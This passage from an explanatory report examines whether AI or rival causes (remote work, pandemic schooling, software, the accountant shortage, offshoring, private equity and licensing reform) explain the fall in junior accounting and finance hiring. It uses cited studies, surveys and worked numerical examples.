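The two studies use different data and define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job, which their data provider estimated from job titles and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. If a bank gives a junior analyst's job to a 33-year-old career changer instead of a new graduate, the junior share stays the same under the first definition but falls under the second. The age-based definition may be more relevant to students, since a new graduate misses out on the job in this case.

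Remote work seems a particularly weak explanation for bookkeepers. A standard classification lists bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers as jobs that people can't do from home, although both are highly exposed to AI. Even among jobs that can't be done from home, young workers in the payroll records did worse in occupations more exposed to AI.

For accountants and analysts, whose jobs suit both remote work and AI, these may not be rival explanations. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could then take over. A manager who already sends reconciliations to a junior at home as files with written instructions would need to change little to send them to an AI agent instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that firms that adopted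 remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work helped cause AI adoption, adjusting for remote work would also remove part of AI's effect.

### Education

Disrupted schooling during the pandemic is the hardest explanation to separate from AI, and the most important one for accounting and finance graduates. Someone who graduated at 22 in 2026 was about 16 when schools closed. If recent graduates are less well prepared, employers may hire fewer of them in every field that requires a degree. Unlike higher interest rates, this problem would last for years, so it could explain why the decline has continued.

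AI could also reduce demand for the codified knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education could hide AI's effect. Suppose AI cuts junior jobs by 10% in every occupation that requires a degree and doesn't affect any others. A comparison of occupations with the same share of graduates would then find no effect, even though AI had caused all the losses. If poor preparation had caused the fall instead, a comparison that didn't adjust for education would wrongly attribute the fall to AI.

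Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment for education as a range, from about 9 to 18 percentage points. The lower figure is less secure. At firms in the data since 2021, the sample they use for their 19% figure, the adjustment reduced the gap from 19.3 points to a statistically insignificant 5.9.

A student deciding between accounting and another degree is mostly choosing among graduate jobs, so comparisons with cleaners or carpenters are less relevant. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people in the more exposed occupations did only slightly worse than those in the less exposed ones. On this evidence, choosing a less exposed graduate profession would not have helped much.

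AI may still have had a considerable effect on accountants. The comparison leaves out the least exposed occupations, because none of them has a workforce in which more than 35% are graduates. The occupations it covers all have some exposure to AI, and if AI reduced junior hiring in all of them, the differences between them would be small. A general slump in graduate hiring would also produce small differences.

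Bookkeeping is different because most bookkeepers don't need a degree. In occupations with few graduates, young people did clearly worse in the jobs more exposed to AI. Neither a weak graduate market nor remote work explains that pattern well, so AI is a more plausible explanation for bookkeepers than for accountants. Ordinary software, which had been reducing clerical work for years, is another possible cause.

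## The accountant shortage, offshoring and earlier software

Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work affected most office jobs, but accounting and finance were also changing for reasons of their own. Long before ChatGPT, students were leaving accounting for finance, firms were sending work abroad and software was doing some of the junior work. Anyone who compares 2022 with 2026 could mistake the effects of any of these trends for effects of AI. They could also miss a real effect of AI if firms used it to do the work of accountants they couldn't find.

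### Why students left accounting

Friedman and colleagues report that accounting's share of US business graduates fell from 22% in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance's share rose from 10% to 16%. Accounting majors also fell further behind in pay. The median accounting major earned about $5,000 a year less than the median finance major in 2009, and $17,000 less in 2021.

Professional bodies mostly attributed the shortage to students being put off by the extra year of study, the long hours and the profession's dull image. Friedman and colleagues tested a different explanation, that employers wanted fewer accountants because software did more of the work. They found that as industries spent more on software, jobs for accounting majors grew more slowly than jobs for finance majors, which fits this explanation. But the slower growth could also mean that employers couldn't find accountants to hire.

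Pay helps to distinguish a shortage of accountants from weak demand for them, because it rises in a shortage and falls when demand is weak. Suppose a city has 100 accountants who earn $70,000 each, and the number falls to 90. If ten left the profession, employers would compete for the rest, and pay might rise to $75,000. If software took over the work of ten, employers would have less reason to compete, and pay might fall to $66,000.

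Friedman and colleagues found that an 11% rise in software spending was associated with a pay rise of a little over 0.5% for finance majors and no measurable change for accounting majors. To test whether licensing rules explained this, they compared people in the same state and year, who faced the same rules, and found a similar pattern. To test whether it reflected a general boom, in which firms buy more of everything, they added equipment spending to the analysis. Finance majors' pay did not rise with equipment spending as it did with software spending.

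The results are good evidence that software weakened demand for accountants relative to finance graduates, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole decline in accounting degrees. If supply and demand both shrink, the number of accountants falls but pay may hardly move, which is close to what the study found. The pay data start in 2009, just after the financial crisis, so part of the widening gap may reflect finance's recovery. The data also start too late to test what caused one of the steepest falls in accounting's share, which came in the late 1990s, when many states were introducing the extra year of study.

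Friedman and colleagues also found that where accounting majors' pay was 10% lower relative to finance majors', the ratio of accounting to finance students was about 5% lower three years later. The link was weaker after one year and had disappeared after five. However, the pay gap explained only about 3% of the variation in this ratio between states and years, so other influences on students' choices must have been much larger. The researchers had to assume that people chose their major at 20 in the state where they now live, which is wrong for anyone who moved to another state for a job.

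### How weak demand can lead to a shortage

UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* explains how software can lead to a shortage of accountants. Software takes over some entry-level work, so employers see little reason to raise starting pay, which leads students to choose finance instead. A few years later, firms have too few experienced accountants for the work that software can't do.

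US universities awarded about 79,000 bachelor's and master's degrees in accounting in 2014–15 and 55,152 in 2023–24, according to CPA Trendlines' *New 20-Year Low in College Accounting Graduates*. That is a fall of about 30%, compared with a 13% fall in total undergraduate enrolment over a similar period. Boyle, Burger and Mazumder (2025) found that the decline in accounting ran across types of institution and groups of students.

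Most people who graduated in 2023–24 had chosen their subject before ChatGPT existed. A firm that recruited fewer accounting graduates in 2024 may therefore have had fewer to choose from. In that case, the number of young accountants would fall even if no employer had changed its hiring plans.

Experienced accountants were also leaving, to retire or take other jobs. More than 300,000 US accountants and auditors left their jobs between 2019 and 2021, according to FM magazine's *Accounting talent*. That figure includes people whom new recruits replaced. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Bloomberg analysis that found a net drop of 340,000 accountants over five years.

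Accounting Today's *Accounting grad numbers continue to decline* reports that the number of new CPA exam candidates fell by about a third, from 42,626 in 2023 to 28,082 in 2024. The number fell because candidates had rushed to start before a new exam format arrived in January 2024, not because students were giving up on the profession after ChatGPT's release. In 2025, first-time candidates were at their highest level since 2018, excluding that rush, according to the AICPA, the main US professional body for CPAs.

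### When a shortage causes automation

A shortage of accountants can also push firms to buy software. Kim, Sutherland and Vetter (2025) tested this in *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change*, using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened reporting and audit rules for US public companies. Private companies did not have to follow the new rules, but they hired from the same pool of accountants.

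Kim and colleagues compared states by their number of public companies per accountant from 1999 to 2008. The law creates more extra work in a state with five public companies per 1,000 accountants than in a state with one, so private companies in the first state should find it harder to keep their accountants. To identify when a private firm adopted accounting software, they searched the résumés of 33 million people at 2.4 million such firms for phrases such as "install QuickBooks".

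In the states with the fewest accountants per public company, accountants' pay rose by $1.11 an hour more than in the states with the most. More private firms in the states with the fewest also began using accounting software from 2004, when larger public companies first had to comply with the law's internal-control rules. The two groups of states had shown no such difference before then. Adoption of anti-virus software did not follow the same pattern, which suggests that firms facing the shortage were not just buying more software of every kind.

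The number of accountants per private firm then fell further in the states with the worst shortages. The accountants who remained did somewhat more purchasing, planning and profit analysis. Hiring also became less concentrated in January, the start of the busy season.

The same could be happening with AI. If a company can't replace two accountants who retire, it may buy an AI agent to close the books. A researcher would later find that companies with AI employ fewer accountants and might conclude that AI had displaced them, even though the vacancies came first. But AI may still reduce accounting jobs in the long run. If more graduates become available in 2028, the company may not reopen the two jobs because it will already have the agent.

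### Easier routes to a licence

For decades, the 150-hour rule for CPA licences effectively required a fifth year of study in most states, followed by a year of professional experience, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths*. Students had to pay for the extra year and give up a year's salary.

In 2025 the AICPA and the association of state accountancy boards changed their model law, which states can adopt or adapt. Liger-Burton (2025), in *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*, sets out its three routes, all of which also require passing the CPA exam:

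- a graduate degree in accounting and one year of experience
- a bachelor's degree, 30 more credit hours and one year of experience
- a bachelor's degree and two years of experience

The third route is new, and it replaces a year of tuition with a year of paid work. According to CFO Brew's *RIP 150-hour rule*, 38 states had introduced new routes by spring 2026 and ten more were working on changes. Hagy (2026) reported in *States overhaul 150-hour rule* that only a few states had yet to act by late June. The mayor of Washington, D.C., signed a similar bill in August, subject to congressional review.

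Friedman and colleagues doubt that such reforms alone can reverse the decline in accounting degrees, because the reforms don't address weak demand. The reforms will also complicate any study of graduate hiring around 2026 and 2027. Suppose a state produces 1,000 accounting graduates a year, half of whom used to stay for a fifth year. If everyone stopped staying at once, the 500 finishing their fifth year would look for work alongside all 1,000 new graduates, up to 50% more people than usual for that one year. More graduates would fail to find jobs, and starting pay might fall, even if AI had no effect.

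### The recovery in enrolment

Accounting enrolment has been growing again since 2024. The number of students in four-year programmes rose by 4.8% in spring 2024, 12.7% in spring 2025 and 8.9% in spring 2026, when it reached 205,180, according to WICPA's *Student enrollment in accounting continues to rise, data shows* (2026). The 2025 increase only returned the number to its spring 2020 level, CFO Dive reports.

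Despite the recovery elsewhere, enrolment at two-year colleges and related programmes fell by 3.2% to 64,900 in spring 2026, the AICPA reports. These programmes are a common route into bookkeeping, a shrinking occupation.

Some of the growth has come at the expense of other subjects. One in eight undergraduate business students majored in accounting in autumn 2025, up from one in nine in 2023, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Undergraduate enrollment in accounting continues to rise*. Computing enrolment at four-year colleges fell by a further 12.4% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Both subjects lead to jobs that are highly exposed to language models, but students seem to think accounting is the safer choice.

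Higher pay may have helped enrolment recover. According to FM magazine, accounting salaries rose by an average of 12% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Enrolment picked up one to three years later, roughly the delay that Friedman and colleagues found in earlier data. The slump in technology hiring and the easier licensing rules probably helped too.

The first of these larger classes began to reach employers around 2026, as some large firms were cutting graduate intakes. If starting pay stagnates, the extra graduates will be one reason, and studies that measure only demand for graduates will leave it out.

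### What vacancy surveys can show

Many articles on the shortage rely on employer surveys. Thomson Reuters' *Senior accountants are now corporate America’s toughest finance hire, new report says* describes one from March 2026, in which 203 finance leaders reported an average of 17 open accounting and finance roles per company, up from five in 2025 and two in 2024. Personiv, which published the survey, sells outsourced accounting. In its *Beyond Hiring*, the head of that business says the "time for doubling down on recruiting has passed".

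The figures themselves also give reason for doubt. The average number of open roles more than tripled, while the share of leaders who saw a shortage fell slightly, from 87% to 84%. An average can jump if a few large companies join the sample. For example, if 190 companies had five open roles each and 13 had about 190 each, the average would be 17, but the median would still be five.

Controllers Council's *2026 Corporate Finance & Accounting Talent Study Infographic* (2026) reports a surplus of talent in 2025, when Personiv was reporting the worst shortage it had yet found. For 2026, the council found minor shortages at 46% of respondents' organisations and significant ones at 15%.

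Robert Half's *Accountant shortage* reports that 62% of finance leaders have trouble hiring or keeping accountants, and that unemployment in the profession is only 1% to 2%. Robert Half is a recruitment company, so it earns money when employers struggle to hire. Unemployment among accountants can also be low even when hiring of beginners is weak, because a graduate who never gets a first accounting job usually doesn't count as an unemployed accountant.

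Journal of Accountancy's *The accounting graduate pipeline* reports that 75% of respondents to an AICPA survey of accounting firms expected to hire at least as many graduates in 2025 as in 2024. But the AICPA wants students to choose accounting, and the NYSSCPA, New York's state society of CPAs, notes that too few firms responded to draw reliable conclusions. In the same survey, a quarter of the firms' new graduates in 2024 had not majored in accounting, so a firm's graduate hiring can overstate its demand for accounting degrees.

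Pay is a better guide to the shortage than any of these surveys. *The Accounting Pipeline Shortage*, from Big 4 Transparency, a newsletter on accountants' pay, describes research showing that accounting salaries recently kept pace with those in comparable fields or did slightly better, although they trailed inflation. Accounting pay had been falling behind finance pay until 2021, so the change is a sign of a real shortage in the years that followed. Employers projected that pay for accounting and finance graduates would rise 1.5% in 2026, which suggests that any shortage of beginners has since eased.

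Companies can be short of senior staff even when demand for juniors is weak. Thomson Reuters reports that companies are competing for a shrinking pool of experienced accountants, and graduates can't fill those jobs for several years. A severe shortage of accountants is therefore weak evidence that graduates will easily find a first job.

### Offshoring

Accounting firms and banks were moving work to lower-wage countries long before language models appeared. A junior in India can compare invoices with a ledger, prepare a tax return or process payments for a fraction of the US wage. US tax preparers generally need a client's consent before sending return information abroad, but they can get it with a form.

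According to press and company reports from 2024 and 2025, EY's Global Delivery Services, with centres in countries such as India, the Philippines and Poland, had more than 60,000 of EY's roughly 400,000 staff. JPMorganChase employed about 55,000 people in India, roughly one in six of its workforce, and Goldman Sachs employed more than 8,000 there. Many of these people write software or run computer systems, so the figures don't show how many accounting or analyst jobs moved offshore, or when.

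The effects of offshoring are especially easy to confuse with those of AI because both affect similar tasks. Work that a firm can send to Bengaluru is usually digital, follows written instructions and needs little contact with the client, and these traits also make it suitable for a language model. A study that ranks jobs by exposure to AI will therefore tend to also rank them by how easily they can move abroad. Remote work probably made offshoring easier, since a manager who has learned to supervise juniors by video can supervise them in another country.

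The shortage gives firms another reason to move work abroad. In a survey by Personiv, an outsourcing company, 94% of finance leaders used outsourcing to help fill open positions. The share is probably lower among companies in general, because Personiv's contacts are more likely than others to outsource. Some of the outsourced work may also have stayed in the United States.

### Private equity

Private equity funds, which buy businesses to sell them later at a profit, have also begun to change how accounting firms operate. In 2021 TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper, a New York firm. In 2024 New Mountain Capital led the purchase of a majority stake in Grant Thornton's US tax and advisory business. Hellman & Friedman and Valeas bought into Baker Tilly the same year, and Baker Tilly merged with Moss Adams in 2025. US rules require CPAs to control firms that sign audits, so these deals usually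 split a firm in two. The partners keep the audit business, and the investors buy into a separate company that sells tax and advisory services.

Partners who own a firm often hesitate to spend this year's profit on software that will pay off after they retire. A private equity fund has money to invest and usually plans to sell its stake within several years, so it has more reason to merge back offices, buy AI tools and send work abroad quickly. New Mountain sold its stake in another firm, Citrin Cooperman, to Blackstone in 2025, about three years after buying it.

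This makes it harder to measure AI's effect. Suppose a firm gets new owners, adopts an AI agent and starts using an offshore centre in the same year, then hires fewer juniors. Comparing it with firms that have no AI would make the whole drop in hiring look like the agent's effect. A fairer comparison would use firms that had also sold a stake to investors but had not yet adopted AI.

### How AI and offshoring affect each other

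AI can replace offshore staff or make it easier to use them. The table shows an invented example in which a US firm must prepare and review a batch of reconciliations. A US junior costs $45 an hour, an offshore junior $15 and a US senior $90. The senior's review takes 10 hours if a US junior prepares the work and 15 hours with each of the other methods. The AI software costs $200.

| How the firm does the work | US junior hours | Offshore hours | Total cost |
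|---|---|---|---|
| US junior | 100 | 0 | $5,400 |
| Offshore junior | 0 | 110 | $3,000 |
| AI, checked by a US junior | 20 | 0 | $2,450 |
| AI, checked by an offshore junior | 0 | 25 | $1,925 |

If the firm has already moved the work abroad, adding AI cuts offshore hours from 110 to 25 and doesn't change US hours. AI has displaced offshore workers, but this wouldn't appear in US payroll records. If client rules then require the firm to move the work back to the US, it needs 20 hours from a US junior, and AI seems to have created US work.

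If the work is still in the United States, the firm saves most by using AI and offshoring together. AI alone would remove 80 of the junior's 100 hours, and offshoring alone would remove all 100. If the firm does both, there is no single correct way to divide the lost hours between AI and offshoring.

AI may also help firms offshore harder work. A manager might not trust an overseas junior to draft a memo on an unusual lease, but might allow it if a language model checked the draft against the contract first. A US junior would then lose the task to a person abroad because of AI. In Personiv's survey, 93% of finance leaders said AI and automation had reduced their current or future need for staff. Almost all of them also used outsourcing, so the survey can't separate its effect from that of AI and automation.

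### A worked case: a firm cuts its graduate intake by a fifth

Suppose a large accounting firm hires 400 graduates this year instead of 500, and its chief executive mentions AI. Lower staff turnover, offshoring or weak demand for consulting could equally explain the cut. The firm's own records could separate them, starting from two simple relationships:

graduates hired = juniors who left or moved up + change in the number of juniors

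US junior hours = number of projects × junior hours per project × share of those hours worked in the US

The firm started each year with 1,500 US juniors. Last year 500 left or moved up, and it hired 500 to replace them. This year only 460 left or moved up, so it needed 40 fewer recruits to stay the same size. It hired 400, which cut the number of juniors by 60, or 4%. If juniors work the same hours as before, the second relationship can be used to divide up those 60 places.

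| Measure | Last year | This year | Effect on graduates hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors who left or moved up | 500 | 460 | −40 |
| Share of junior hours worked abroad | 20% | 21.6% | −30 |
| Number of projects (last year = 100) | 100 | 99 | −15 |
| Junior hours per project (last year = 100) | 100 | 99 | −15 |
| Graduates hired | 500 | 400 | −100 |

Lower turnover is the largest cause in this example, and personnel records would be enough to show it. The number of projects in each department would show weak consulting demand. If a fifth of the firm's junior work is in consulting, a 5% fall in that work reduces total junior work by 1%. The cut in recruitment should then be mostly in consulting, and audit hiring should hardly change. Timesheets would show how much work had moved abroad.

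AI is an obvious possible cause of only the last 15 lost places, and older software or simpler projects could also have cut the hours. The firm could check by comparing offices, since large employers seldom give everyone a new tool on the same day. Suppose half of its offices received an AI agent in January and the other half are still waiting. Suppose also that junior hours per project have since fallen by 1.5% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, and that the two groups had moved together before. The agent would then have saved about 1% of junior hours in half of the firm, which would account for seven or eight of the 100 lost places.

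That estimate could be too low. If work moved abroad faster in the offices with the agent, AI may also have caused some of the offshoring. The partners may also have cut recruitment because they expect AI to save time in 2028. In that case, the firm would have fewer juniors than its current work requires, and timesheets would show each of them working longer hours. The firm's staffing plan should state what savings the partners assumed.

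The firm should also check how many graduates it tried to hire. If it made 550 offers, raised starting pay and still filled only 400 places, it has a shortage of applicants. If it made 420 offers and held pay steady while applications doubled, it wanted fewer people. This applies Friedman and colleagues' pay test to one employer.

People outside the firm have much less information. PwC gave AI, low turnover and its service centres abroad as reasons for its planned cut, without saying how much each contributed. An outsider could estimate turnover from online career profiles, and demand from the revenue that large firms publish for each line of business, but would need the firm to provide hours per project and the dates when each office received AI.
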